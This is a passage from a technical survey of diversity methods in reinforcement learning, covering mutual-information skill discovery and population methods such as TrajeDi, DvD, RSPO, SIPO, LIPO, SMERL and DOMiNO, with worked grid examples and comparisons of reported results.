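Rewarding distance clearly helped in the mazes and with the finger. On the two arm tasks, METRA did no better than DIAYN, and LSD did worse when the task was only to move the arm. The paper's text gives 80% for DIAYN, CSD and METRA on that task, but its table gives 68 to 71%. The team that ran the comparison also designed the winning method, and using six skills may suit some methods better than others. Coverage counts the positions reached, so high coverage does not mean that any skill is useful.

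### The polytope of possible behaviours

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which skills mutual information selects when the search can choose among all policies. Like AutoQD, they represent each policy by its occupancy, but $\rho(s)$ here covers only states and not actions. If rewards depend only on the state, then the return, apart from a constant factor, is

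$$\sum_s \rho(s)\,r(s).$$

Any weighted average of two achievable occupancies is also achievable, for example by choosing one of the two policies at random at the start of each episode. The achievable occupancies therefore form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, called vertices. Since the return is linear in $\rho$, every reward has an optimal policy at some vertex. Every vertex is also optimal for some reward.

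In an invented example, an agent moves between a left room, a corridor and a right room. It starts in the corridor and must leave it at every visit. In either room it can stay or try to return to the corridor. The door of the left room always opens, but the door of the right room opens on only one try in three. In the long run, four policies form the vertices:

| Policy | Time in left room, corridor, right room | Divergence from the average | Probability in the optimum | Return if rewards are 0, 2, 1 |
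|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stay in the left room | 1, 0, 0 | 0.81 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2. Go between left room and corridor | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.81 | 2/9 | 1 |
| 3. Go between right room and corridor | 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 4. Stay in the right room | 0, 0, 1 | 0.81 | 4/9 | 1 |

In the drawing, the bottom corners of the triangle represent an agent that spends all its time in the left or the right room, and the top corner, C, represents one that spends all its time in the corridor. The agent cannot reach the dotted part because it cannot stay in the corridor. The polytope is the area between the four numbered policies.

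```
                C
              .   .
            .       .
          .           .
        2 - -           .
      /       - - - - -   .
    /                   - - 3
  /             x             \
1 - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - 4
```

Mutual information is the average KL divergence between each skill's occupancy and x, the average occupancy of all skills. Maximising it puts probability only on the policies furthest from x, which lie at vertices. Here x is (4/9, 1/9, 4/9). Policies 1, 2 and 4 each have a divergence of $\log(9/4)$, or 0.81, from x. Policy 3 is closer, so the search gives it no probability.

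Adding more labels does not make policy 3 one of the learned skills. With nine equally likely labels, the optimum assigns three labels to policy 1, two to policy 2 and four to policy 4. Yet policy 3 is the best policy if the reward is 0 in the left room, 2 in the corridor and 1 in the right room. Its average reward is then 1.25 per step, compared with 1 for the best learned skill.

### How many skills the objective can recover

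The 2021 paper proves that maximising mutual information recovers at most $|S|$ distinct skills, where $|S|$ is the number of states. Every skill in use must have the same divergence from the average occupancy. The average has $|S|-1$ unknowns, because its entries sum to 1, and the common divergence is one more. Each skill adds one equation, so $|S|$ skills generally determine all $|S|$ unknowns. There can be fewer skills, as in one of the paper's three-state examples, which yields only two.

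With $|A|$ actions, the state polytope can have up to $|A|^{|S|}$ vertices. The objective omits every vertex whose divergence from the average is below the maximum, even though each one is optimal for some reward. Giving the discriminator actions as well as states raises the limit to $|S|\cdot|A|$ skills, but these may not cover more vertices of the state polytope. In one example, three of the six vertices remained uncovered.

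These results rest on several assumptions:

- The states and actions are finite, and rewards depend only on the state.
- The search finds the exact maximum, can represent every policy, and chooses how much probability each one gets.
- For the limit of $|S|$, the vertices must not happen to lie at equal divergence from the same average.

The last condition fails if both doors in the example always open. All four policies then have a divergence of 0.81, and the objective is as high with only three of the skills as with all four.

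DIAYN does not fit the model exactly, because it fixes the number of labels and their probabilities. With two labels in the three-room example, one skill could stay in the right room while the other divides its time between the left room and the corridor in any proportion the doors allow. Every such pair reaches the maximum of $\log 2$, but most of these second skills lie along an edge of the polytope rather than at a vertex. A neural network that shares parameters between skills may also be unable to represent some policies.

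Eysenbach and colleagues do find one sense in which the skills are optimal. The skills' average occupancy is the best starting point if an adversary then chooses the reward and the agent is penalised for both lost return and KL divergence from that starting point. The result assumes that the agent can adjust its occupancy directly, which real algorithms cannot do.

### What the skills say about solutions to a task

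A skill that happens to solve a task shows that a solution exists, and two such skills can reveal two strategies. Mountain car is the clearest example, though its episodes end when the car reaches the top. The DIAYN paper notes that the $-\log p(z)$ term can be dropped for tasks like this. No step then has a positive reward, so the agent has an incentive to finish early, which gives it a hint about the task. With the term included, the agent earns a positive reward at every step for a recognisable skill, so it has an incentive to keep the episode going.

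A strategy may exist even if none of the learned skills uses it, just as an empty cell in an archive may be possible to fill. The labels have to cover falling over and walking in circles as well as useful behaviour. The skills that maximise the objective can also leave out the best policy for a particular task, even in an environment with three states.

The objective can also work against alternative solutions to the same task. Suppose the agent in the grid with the block stays at the goal once it arrives, and two of ten DIAYN skills get there by routes A and B. At the goal, the discriminator can only guess between the two skills with 50% probability, so each earns 1.61 per step instead of 2.30. The total reward over a long episode rises if one of them waits in an unused cell instead. DIAYN therefore tends to find different destinations rather than different routes to the same one. LSD and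 METRA do not favour either route, because the rewards along a path add up to $(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))\cdot z$, which depends only on where the path starts and ends.

Adding a task reward changes this balance, because the agent can then earn more by solving the task in recognisably different ways. *UpSkill* (2026) applies this to language models by adding a mutual-information objective to training on problems whose answers a program can check. Other methods require each skill to achieve a near-optimal return.

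Skills learned without the task reward also don't show which policies ordinary training on the task would reach, because skill discovery and task training follow different gradients. A skill at a vertex is optimal for some reward, but that does not identify its goal.

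## Rewarding a policy for differing from other policies

Skill discovery usually omits the task reward and trains for behaviour that identifies a label. Other methods keep the task reward and also make each policy differ from others trained on the same task. RePPO does this with a hand-chosen descriptor. Others compare the policies' actions, the states they visit, or how well they cooperate with each other.

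### Training policies together or one at a time

Suppose a designer wants $M$ policies that are at least a distance $\delta$ apart under some measure $D$. Population training learns them all at once:

$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_M}\ \sum_i J(\pi_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi_i,\pi_j)\ge\delta\ \text{ for all } i\ne j.$$

Iterative training learns one policy normally and freezes it. Each later run maximises return while keeping its policy at least $\delta$ away from every frozen one. For ten policies, population training has to satisfy 45 constraints at once, while an iterative run has at most nine.

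The iterative approach is greedy, so an early choice can rule out later ones. In a simple example, policies are numbers between 0 and 1, and the return is 10 at 0.5 and falls steadily to 9 at both ends. If two policies must be 1 apart, population training picks the two ends, for a total return of 18. Iterative training picks 0.5 first, and then no other policy is far enough away.

Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, prove that halving the required distance solves this, because iterative training with $\delta/2$ has a total return at least as high as population training with $\delta$. In the example, iterative training then picks 0.5 followed by one end, for a total of 19. Two policies at least $\delta$ apart cannot both be closer than $\delta/2$ to the same frozen policy, so each frozen policy excludes at most one member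 of the best population. The next run can choose any member that is not excluded. The proof assumes that every run finds the exact optimum and that $D$ obeys the triangle inequality, which many measures in use do not.

Fu and colleagues also compared the two approaches on a task where an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching any landmark. With four landmarks and four policies, population training found 2.0 landmarks on average and iterative training found 3.5. With five of each, the averages were 2.2 and 4.5, over six seeds. If all landmarks were equally easy to reach, independent runs without any reward for diversity would find about 2.7 of the four landmarks and 3.4 of the five, so population training may have done worse than just changing the seed. They report that population training converged only when the agents explored very little. The drawback of iterative training is that the runs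 must be done one after another.

### Actions, states and whole trajectories

A common way to compare policies is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how far several distributions are from their average $\bar p$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_1,\dots,p_n)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_i}\left[\log\frac{p_i(x)}{\bar p(x)}\right].$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and $\log n$ if they do not overlap. In the grid with the block, suppose one policy always takes route A and another takes each route half the time. On average, the two take route A with probability 3/4, so

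$$\mathrm{JSD}=\tfrac12\log\tfrac{1}{3/4}+\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac12\log\tfrac{1/2}{3/4}+\tfrac12\log\tfrac{1/2}{1/4}\Big)\approx 0.14+0.07\approx 0.22.$$

If the second policy always took route B, the divergence would be $\log 2$, or 0.69. The divergence is the mutual information between the trajectory and a label that says which policy produced it, so it has the same maximum as DIAYN's objective.

The result depends on what $x$ is. Suppose the agent has five buttons, two of which move it up. Two policies both go over the block, but they press different buttons for the one upward move. Their action probabilities at the start do not overlap at all, yet they visit the same cells and earn the same return. The table compares this pair with a pair that takes different routes:

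| What the JSD compares | Over the block and under it | Over the block with different buttons |
|---|---|---|
| The action at each step, averaged over steps | 0.54 or 0.10 | 0.12 |
| The cells visited | 0.59 | 0 |
| The whole sequence of cells and actions | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Comparing whole trajectories makes the change of button look as important as the change of route. If we compare single actions instead, the divergence between the two routes depends on what each policy would do in cells that only the other visits. If it would press buttons at random there, the divergence is 0.54. If both policies would head sensibly for the goal from any cell, they disagree only at the start and the divergence is 0.10, which is less than for the change of button.

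Only the comparison of visited cells gives the right result for both pairs here, but it ignores how far apart the cells are. Fu and colleagues give the example of an agent crossing a five-by-five grid between opposite corners. Two paths that share no intermediate cells with a path along the upper edge count as equally different from it, even though one stays much closer to the edge. Under a measure based on single actions, two paths near the diagonal differed four times as much from each other as one of them did from a path along the edge. Measures based on the distance between visited cells reversed that order, as a person would.

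The problem also occurs in larger games. In simulated football, a player who stands idle far from the ball can choose actions at random without affecting the attack. The idle player can therefore earn all of the reward for different actions.

### TrajeDi: diversity for the sake of cooperation

In cooperative games, agents usually learn by playing with copies of themselves, which is called self-play. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs to test whether their strategies are compatible. Canaan and colleagues cite a Hanabi agent that scored over 20 out of 25 in self-play but close to zero with independently trained copies.

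Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, try to close this gap by training an agent with a varied set of partners. Their objective, TrajeDi, is a JSD over trajectories with an adjustable discount $\gamma$. This discount is separate from the one on rewards. For step $t$ of a trajectory $\tau$, policy $i$ gets the weight

$$\delta_{i,t}(\tau)=\prod_{t'}\pi_i(a_{t'}\mid s_{t'})^{\gamma^{|t-t'|}},$$

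and the objective replaces $p_i/\bar p$ in the JSD with $\delta_{i,t}$ divided by its average over the policies, then averages the logarithm over steps. With $\gamma=1$, every action counts fully at every step, which gives the last row of the table. With $\gamma=0$, only the action at step $t$ counts, which gives the first row. The probabilities of the environment's own moves cancel, so the algorithm needs only the policies' action probabilities.

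Lupu and colleagues consider lower values of $\gamma$ crucial in games with many nearly identical solutions. Otherwise, policies could reach the maximum by differing in one trivial action of a long episode. But the grid shows that a low value can also make a real change of strategy look small if the change depends on a single decision.

The full method trains $n$ diverse policies and one more policy, the common best response, which has to play well with all of them:

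$$\max\ \sum_{i=1}^n\big[J(\mathrm{BR},\pi_i)+J(\pi_i,\pi_i)\big]+J(\mathrm{BR},\mathrm{BR})+\alpha\,\mathrm{JSD}_\gamma(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n).$$

A small game shows why diversity helps. One player picks one of ten rows, and the other picks one of ten columns. They earn 1 if both pick the same number from 3 to 10, or if the column player picks 1 and the row player picks 1 or 2. Neighbouring numbers from 3 to 10 earn 0.02, and all other combinations earn nothing. In self-play, any combination that earns 1 is optimal. With an unfamiliar partner, play is safe only if both sides settle on column 1, which wins with either row 1 or row 2.

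With two policies in the population, the return terms add up to at most 5. If both policies and the best response choose row 5 and column 5, the return terms reach 5, but the JSD is 0. If the policies choose different numbers from 3 to 10, the JSD is 0.69, but the best response can match only one of them, and the return terms fall to about 4. If one policy chooses row 1, the other chooses row 2, and both use column 1, the total is $5+0.69\alpha$. The diversity bonus therefore leads the best response to column 1.

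Lupu and colleagues trained 50 such populations, and the best responses to them earned as much in cross-play as in self-play. Individual agents, and best responses to populations trained without the bonus, did only slightly better than chance in cross-play.

The full paper of the same title (Lupu, Cui and colleagues, 2021) applies TrajeDi to Hanabi. All the agents started from Other-Play, a training method that stops them from relying on arbitrary labels such as particular card colours.

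| | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Other-Play agents | 24.24 | 23.65 |
| Best response to a pool of them | 24.17 | 23.66 |
| Best response to a pool with TrajeDi | 24.22 | 24.09 |

The pool alone made no difference, so the improvement of 0.43 points came from the diversity objective. This gain is small compared with the 25 points available, but Other-Play had already made the agents largely compatible.

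*Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) builds on TrajeDi by training a separate population under each of several modified rewards and having the best-response policies vote on every action.

### Diversity via Determinants: a penalty for clustering

Rewarding the average distance between policies can leave a population in a few tight clusters. Suppose three policies lie on a line at 0, 5 and 10. Their average pairwise distance is 6.7. If the middle policy moves to 0 and becomes a copy of the first, the average is still 6.7.

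Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore score the population as a whole. Their method, Diversity via Determinants (DvD), describes each policy by a vector $\phi_i$ of the actions it would take in a sample of states. It then builds a matrix of similarities and uses the determinant as the diversity bonus:

$$K_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi_i-\phi_j\rVert^2}{2l^2}\right),\qquad \text{maximise}\ \sum_i J(\pi_i)+\lambda\det K.$$

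Geometrically, the determinant measures the volume that the policies span. With $l=5$, it is 0.35 for policies at 0, 5 and 10. If the second policy moves to 0, two rows of the matrix are identical and the determinant is 0. If it moves to 0.5 instead, the determinant is only 0.009.

The determinant is never greater than 1, so if every suboptimal policy loses more than $\Delta$ in return and $\lambda$ is below $\Delta$, no gain in diversity can make up for a policy being suboptimal. The paper's guarantee is that, if the task has enough optimal policies, the best population under these conditions consists of distinct optimal ones. The guarantee covers small problems with a finite table of states, and "distinct" means only that two policies choose different actions in some state.

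The right value of $\lambda$ is unknown in practice, so DvD switches $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.5 during training and favours whichever value has more often been followed by a higher return.

The determinant cannot show how many strategies a population contains. One exact copy reduces it to zero, so three distinct policies and one copy score the same as four copies. High scores can also be misleading, because the vectors record only actions. Zhou and colleagues used a version of the determinant to measure policies for a StarCraft II battle, and four policies that looked identical on screen scored 0.981 out of 1. A unit that attacks and then moves looks the same as one that moves and then attacks, but the two choose different actions at almost every step.

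One remedy is to apply the determinant to a descriptor. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) does this for language-model agents in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. With a descriptor of the places an agent visited, the determinant reward raised the determinant score from 0.0025 to 0.0079, and the agent completed 88% of tasks. A pairwise reward on the same descriptor raised the pairwise score from 0.086 to 0.132, and the agent completed 91% of tasks. The two scores are on different scales, so they cannot be used to judge which reward produced more variety.

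### Reward-Switching Policy Optimization

Reward-Switching Policy Optimization (RSPO) is the iterative method by Zhou and colleagues that found the chase in Monster-Hunt. A fixed bonus for novelty can distort the task, because the policy may settle where the sum of bonus and return is high rather than at a good solution. RSPO instead decides for each trajectory which reward applies. It calculates how surprising the trajectory would be under each frozen policy $\pi_j$:

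$$\mathrm{NLL}(\tau;\pi_j)=-\sum_t\log\pi_j(a_t\mid s_t).$$

If this is at least $\delta$ for every frozen policy, the new policy learns from the task reward alone. If it is lower for some $\pi_j$, the algorithm replaces the task reward with $-\log\pi_j(a_t\mid s_t)$ at each step, which encourages actions that $\pi_j$ would rarely take.

In the grid with five buttons, suppose a frozen policy takes route A, presses its preferred button with probability 0.9, and acts at random in cells off its route. Repeating route A gives a surprise of 0.6, and taking route B, which goes underneath, gives 15.0. With $\delta=5$, the new policy earns the task reward only for route B, so it can learn that route without also being rewarded for A. Taking route A with the other upward button gives 4.2, so with a threshold of 4 the change of button would count as a new strategy. RSPO sets its threshold relative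 to how surprising a random policy would be, but someone still has to choose the ratio for each task.

Because action differences can be trivial, RSPO has an optional second novelty reward. RSPO trains a model to predict the rewards that a frozen policy receives, and it rewards the new policy for reaching situations where the prediction is wrong. RSPO did not find the chase in Monster-Hunt without this second reward.

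In another task, four landmarks appeared at random places, and the smallest ones were worth slightly more. RSPO found all four in every setting and was the only method to learn to reach the smallest. Zhou and colleagues also tested PGA-MAP-Elites with a descriptor that identified the nearest landmark, and it found 1.2 landmarks on average in the hardest version. PGA-MAP-Elites did better than RSPO in Escalation, a game in which two agents earn rewards for following a light together and each possible stopping time is a separate strategy. With the length of cooperation as its descriptor, it found ten strategies, compared with 7.7 for RSPO.

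In StarCraft II, the team counted strategies by watching the policies play. Each method trained four policies on each of two maps:

| | Hard map | Easy map |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds only | 2 | 2 |
| Population training with RSPO's measure | 2 | 3 |
| TrajeDi | 3 | 1 |
| RSPO | 4 | 4 |

Two further runs of RSPO on the hard map brought its total to six strategies, including luring the enemy back and forth beneath a cliff and using one unit as bait while the other fired from a distance. These counts depend on the judgement of the method's designers, and the paper isn't consistent about them. Elsewhere it reports only one strategy from new seeds on the hard map.

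Later policies are often worse because RSPO sets no minimum return for them. On HalfCheetah, the average return fell from 2,343 for the first policy to 1,194 for the fifth.

### Rewarding distance between states

Fu and colleagues, who include members of the RSPO team, replaced its action-based measure with the distance between visited states. In one version of their method, SIPO, a new policy loses reward for each state $s$ that is close to the states $s'$ of a frozen policy:

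$$r(s)=-\frac1H\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert s-s'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right],$$

where $H$ is the length of the episode. Another version learns which features of the state separate the policies best. Both raise the weight on this reward while the policy is too close to an earlier one and lower it once the policy is far enough away.

They tested SIPO on three football scenarios with four policies per method. To count strategies, a program recorded which players received the ball and in what order. These are averages over three seeds:

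| | Three against one | Counter-attack | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds only | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| RSPO | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| SIPO, fixed distance | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| SIPO, learned features | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

RSPO found fewer strategies than new seeds did in two of the three scenarios, even though it had done twice as well in StarCraft. With an action-based reward, SIPO found 1.7 strategies for corners instead of 3.0, which supports the explanation that policies earned novelty through irrelevant actions. SIPO found only 0.3 more strategies than new seeds did in the smallest scenario, where four policies leave little room for improvement.

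Measures based on states can mislead as well. Fu and colleagues first scored the football policies by how widely their states were spread. Four policies from ordinary training that always passed to the same player scored 0.0397, while four SIPO policies with different passing routes scored 0.0378. Differences in where the players stood when they shot outweighed the differences in passing.

### Incompatible partners

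None of these measures uses the task reward. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) objects that they therefore reward trivial differences, such as the routes chefs walk in a shared kitchen. Cross-play is a more meaningful test in cooperative games, because two policies that work well together probably follow compatible conventions, even if their actions differ.

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2022) use this idea in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, which introduces a method called LIPO. In its simplest form, the objective rewards a new policy for playing well with itself and badly with an earlier policy $\pi_j$:

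$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi,\pi)-\lambda J(\pi,\pi_j).$$

In the game with four landmarks, where a pair earns 2 for meeting, suppose $\pi_j$ always goes West and $\lambda=0.5$. Another policy that goes West scores $2-1=1$, and one that goes South scores $2-0=2$.

However, a policy can also score 2 without learning a new meeting place. Suppose it begins with a small sidestep and checks whether its partner does the same. If so, both go West and earn 2. If not, it treats the partner as a stranger and sabotages the game by going somewhere else. The sidestep works as a password, so an agent trained with such partners would learn passwords instead of conventions. Cross-play scores alone would not reveal this.

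*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* proposes a fix called mixed-play. Some training episodes begin with a mixture of self-play and cross-play moves. The policy then continues with a copy of itself and is trained to maximize its reward. In the example, the sidestep may be missing from the opening moves even though the partner is a copy, so a policy that sabotages loses the reward of 2. In a long episode, a policy could still get around this by checking for the password again later.

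*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) makes passwords harder to use. Its method builds on off-belief learning, in which an agent interprets past moves as if a fixed policy, such as random play, had chosen them, so it can't learn who its partner is from a sidestep. To make the agents differ, the method adds imagined moves by an earlier policy and penalises the new policy for doing well after them.

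## Requiring alternative policies to perform nearly as well as the best

RSPO keeps policies a certain distance apart, but the later ones can perform much worse than the first. SMERL and DOMiNO, two methods that train several policies on one task, instead maximise diversity while requiring every policy to perform nearly as well as the best.

### Why a weighted sum needs retuning

The simplest way to pursue both aims is to add them with a fixed weight and maximise $J(\pi)+\lambda D(\pi)$, where $D$ is the distance from the policies already found. In the grid with the block, suppose one policy already takes route A. A second policy could copy it, take route B, or wander around for a long time before reaching the goal:

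| Second policy | Return | Distance from the first | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 0 | $10$ |
| Route B | 9 | 1 | $9+\lambda$ |
| Wandering | 2 | 3 | $2+3\lambda$ |

Route B scores highest only if the weight $\lambda$ is between 1 and 3.5. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the task stays the same but the range becomes 10 to 35. A weight of 2, which used to work, now produces a second copy of route A.

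Sometimes no weight works. If the wandering policy were at a distance of 10, route B would need a weight above 1 to beat route A and a weight below 0.78 to beat wandering. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar jump on a simulated two-legged robot that had to stand. As the weight changed, the policies switched abruptly from varied ones that performed poorly to good ones that were alike.

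### The constraint in the grid

The alternative is to solve

$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}\ \text{Diversity}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi_i)\ge\alpha J^*\ \text{ for all } i,$$

where $J^*$ is the best attainable return and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies both sides of the constraint, so $\alpha$ can stay as it is.

In the grid, $J^*$ is 10. With $\alpha=0.95$ a policy must return at least 9.5, which excludes route B. With $\alpha=0.85$ the bar drops to 8.5 and route B passes, but so do slower versions of route A. A policy that bumps into the outer edge twice before it sets off wastes two moves at a cost of 0.5 each, so it also returns 9. The last column of this table compares the share of moves that each policy makes from each cell and adds up the squared differences from route A:

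| Policy | Return | Passes at 0.95 | Passes at 0.85 | Squared distance from route A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | yes | yes | 0 |
| Route A after one bump | 9.5 | yes | yes | 0.02 |
| Route A after two bumps | 9 | no | yes | 0.05 |
| Route A after three bumps | 8.5 | no | yes | 0.09 |
| Route B | 9 | no | yes | 0.25 |

Route B and route A with two bumps have equal returns, so no value of $\alpha$ admits the first and excludes the second, and only the diversity measure can separate them. If the search trains two policies, choosing route B gives a much higher diversity score. If it trains three, the third has to reuse a route, but it can still raise the score by bumping into the edge. Three policies above the return threshold may therefore not be three strategies, and someone still has to check which side of the block each policy takes to count them.

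### Tasks with negative returns

Setting the threshold as a fraction of the best return makes sense only if that return is positive. If reaching the goal in the grid earned no reward, routes A and B would return −3 and −4. The threshold would then be 85% of −3, or −2.55, and even the best policy would fall below it.

Adding a constant to every return solves this but changes what $\alpha$ means. With 103 added, the routes return 100 and 99, and $\alpha=0.95$ admits both route B and a policy that takes route A after ten bumps. Adding a constant to each step can even change which policy is best. With 1 added per move, route A would return 3 and route B, which takes more moves, would return 4.

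The designer can instead fix the permitted loss $\varepsilon$ and require $J(\pi_i)\ge J^*-\varepsilon$. Adding a constant to all returns then doesn't change which policies qualify, but $\varepsilon$ must be rescaled along with the rewards.

### SMERL: a bonus above a threshold

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, use the second form of the constraint. Their method, SMERL, trains one network with a label $z$ and adds the DIAYN reward $\tilde r$, which favours states that reveal the label, only when the policy performs well enough:

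$$r_{\text{SMERL}}=\begin{cases} r+w\,\tilde r & \text{if } J(\pi_z)\ge J^*-\varepsilon,\\ r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the grid with $\varepsilon=1.5$, a policy with a return of 9 receives the bonus for being recognisable, while one with a return of 2 learns from the task reward alone. Above the threshold, SMERL still maximises a weighted sum, so the designer must choose both $w$ and $\varepsilon$.

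The method is meant to cope with changes in the environment. If someone blocks the top row of the grid, route A fails and route B becomes the best policy. Kumar and colleagues consider all altered environments whose best policy would lose at most $\varepsilon$ in the original environment and would behave identically in both. A set that contains every near-optimal policy also contains the best policy for each of these environments. But such a set may require a huge number of labels, and the main experiments used five.

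### DOMiNO: weights that adjust during training

DOMiNO describes each policy by its expected features $\psi$, the average of a vector $\phi(s,a)$ over the states and actions it visits. For a robot, $\phi$ contains the positions and velocities of its joints. The objective rewards each policy for its distance from its nearest neighbour:

$$\text{Diversity}=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\min_{j\ne i}\lVert\psi_i-\psi_j\rVert^2.$$

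If $j$ is the nearest neighbour of policy $i$, this gives policy $i$ a diversity reward at each step of

$$r_d(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot(\psi_i-\psi_j).$$

In the grid, let $\phi$ record which cell the agent is in. The reward then pushes neighbouring policies apart. If one takes route A and the other takes route B, the policy on route B earns 1/8 in each cell that is only on route B and would lose 1/6 in each cell that is only on route A.

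The method combines this with the task reward $r_e$ using a separate weight for each policy:

$$r_i=\sigma(\mu_i)\,r_e+(1-\sigma(\mu_i))\,r_d.$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the weight between 0 and 1, and $\mu_i$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which the algorithm adjusts to enforce the constraint. With a threshold of 8.5, a policy that returns 7 gets a larger weight on the task reward, and a policy that returns 9 gets a larger weight on diversity. The designer chooses $\alpha$, and training finds the weights. There is no proof that training finds the most diverse set, because the methods behind DOMiNO have guarantees for convex problems, and maximising distances is not a convex problem.

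DOMiNO's main version applies the performance threshold to the average reward per step. For robots whose episodes all last equally long, this is equivalent to applying it to the return. The two measures differ in the grid because route B takes more moves than route A and earns 68% as much reward per move.

A second version of the objective lets the designer set a target distance $\ell_0$. It multiplies the diversity reward by $1-(\ell_i/\ell_0)^3$, where $\ell_i$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, so the reward is zero at the target distance and pulls policies together when they are farther apart than that. In the grid, route B exactly fits a target of 0.5, while route A with two bumps already meets a target of 0.2.

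### Estimating the best return and choosing alpha

Both methods must estimate the optimal return $J^*$. SMERL first trains an ordinary agent and uses its return as the estimate. DOMiNO trains its first policy only on the task reward, at the same time as the others, and uses that policy's current performance.

Underestimating the best return makes the constraint too loose. If the reference policy in the grid settles on route B, the estimate is 9, and $\alpha=0.95$ requires a return of only 8.55. Route B then satisfies the constraint, although its return is only 90% of the best. The fraction of the best return that the constraint guarantees is $\alpha$ times the ratio of the estimate to the true optimum, here $0.95\times0.9=0.855$. An overestimate can set a threshold that no policy can reach. SMERL then gives no diversity reward, and DOMiNO shifts its weight to the task reward.

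The estimate also affects training. *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) uses the highest average performance any policy has reached so far, so the threshold never falls. Removing this rule lowered returns, though the paper gives conflicting accounts of how the removal affected diversity. Starting with a high estimate also made the results worse. Braun and colleagues think a low threshold early in training gives the policies time to diverge.

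The choice of $\alpha$ is largely a matter of judgement. Zahavy and colleagues used 0.9 for most robots and 0.7 for BipedalWalker, while Braun and colleagues used 0.8 on two tasks and 0.5 on two others. Lowering $\alpha$ usually increased diversity in the DOMiNO experiments, but not always when the two-legged robot had to walk. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that the policies end up performing close to the required minimum, so $\alpha=0.5$ produces "half walking", which may be less stable and offer less variety than proper walking.

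### Variety and robustness on simulated robots

In a simple navigation task, SMERL's six policies took distinct paths to the goal, while nearly all paths from ordinary training were straight lines. Kumar and colleagues then trained three simulated robots without disturbances and tested them with an obstacle, a sudden force on a joint or a temporary motor failure. They ran each of SMERL's five policies once in the changed environment, chose the best and ran it five more times.

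Averaged over three seeds, SMERL did at least as well as ordinary training with one or five policies in every kind of test. Simply adding the DIAYN reward to the task reward was less consistent, but did better than SMERL when the Walker's motors failed. This table shows the returns of SMERL's policies for one seed of HalfCheetah, which had to reach a target while a force pushed against it:

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
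|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

Policy 3 performed worst with no force applied but was by far the best at a force of 500. At 900, all five policies did badly. The alternatives were less useful against obstacles, where policy 5 was the best at every obstacle height.

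The first row also shows that SMERL does not strictly enforce its constraint. The team set $\varepsilon$ to 10% of the ordinary agent's return, but only policy 4 came within 10% of policy 5. A policy below the threshold loses its bonus but may still fail to improve. Because the returns here are negative, the formula as written would put the threshold above the ordinary agent's own return, so the team presumably used the return's absolute value to set $\varepsilon$.

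DOMiNO trained ten policies for the standing robot with $\alpha=0.9$. Depending on the policy, the robot stood on both legs or on either leg, held the free leg forwards or backwards, spread its legs, or stamped. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) applied an earlier method from the same group to a simulated dog. The dog learned several ways of standing on three legs when trained with a diversity reward, and always stood on four legs without it.

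For the robustness tests, Zahavy and colleagues ran each of DOMiNO's ten policies ten times in the changed environment, then ran the best one 40 more times. Under large disturbances, that policy earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward as a single policy from ordinary training, averaged over 20 seeds. Ten policies trained without a diversity reward did no better than one, so the gain did not come merely from having ten attempts.

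With a diversity weight of 1, SMERL performed about as well as DOMiNO in these tests. DOMiNO's designers ran the comparison and used its diversity reward in both methods. They had first chosen a weight of 0.5 for SMERL, based on results in the undisturbed environment, but it worked less well. That weight produced variety with ten policies but none with any other number. DOMiNO's main advantage is therefore that it needs less tuning.

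### Trajectory First: alternatives that training never reaches

An alternative policy can satisfy the performance constraint and still be missed by the search. Braun and colleagues tested DOMiNO on a robot that had to steer a rod through a maze, push a cube, press a button or flip a cube. In the button task, all five policies from a training run often pressed with the same part of the arm. That part differed between runs with different random seeds, so other solutions were possible, but the diversity reward had not produced them within a single run.

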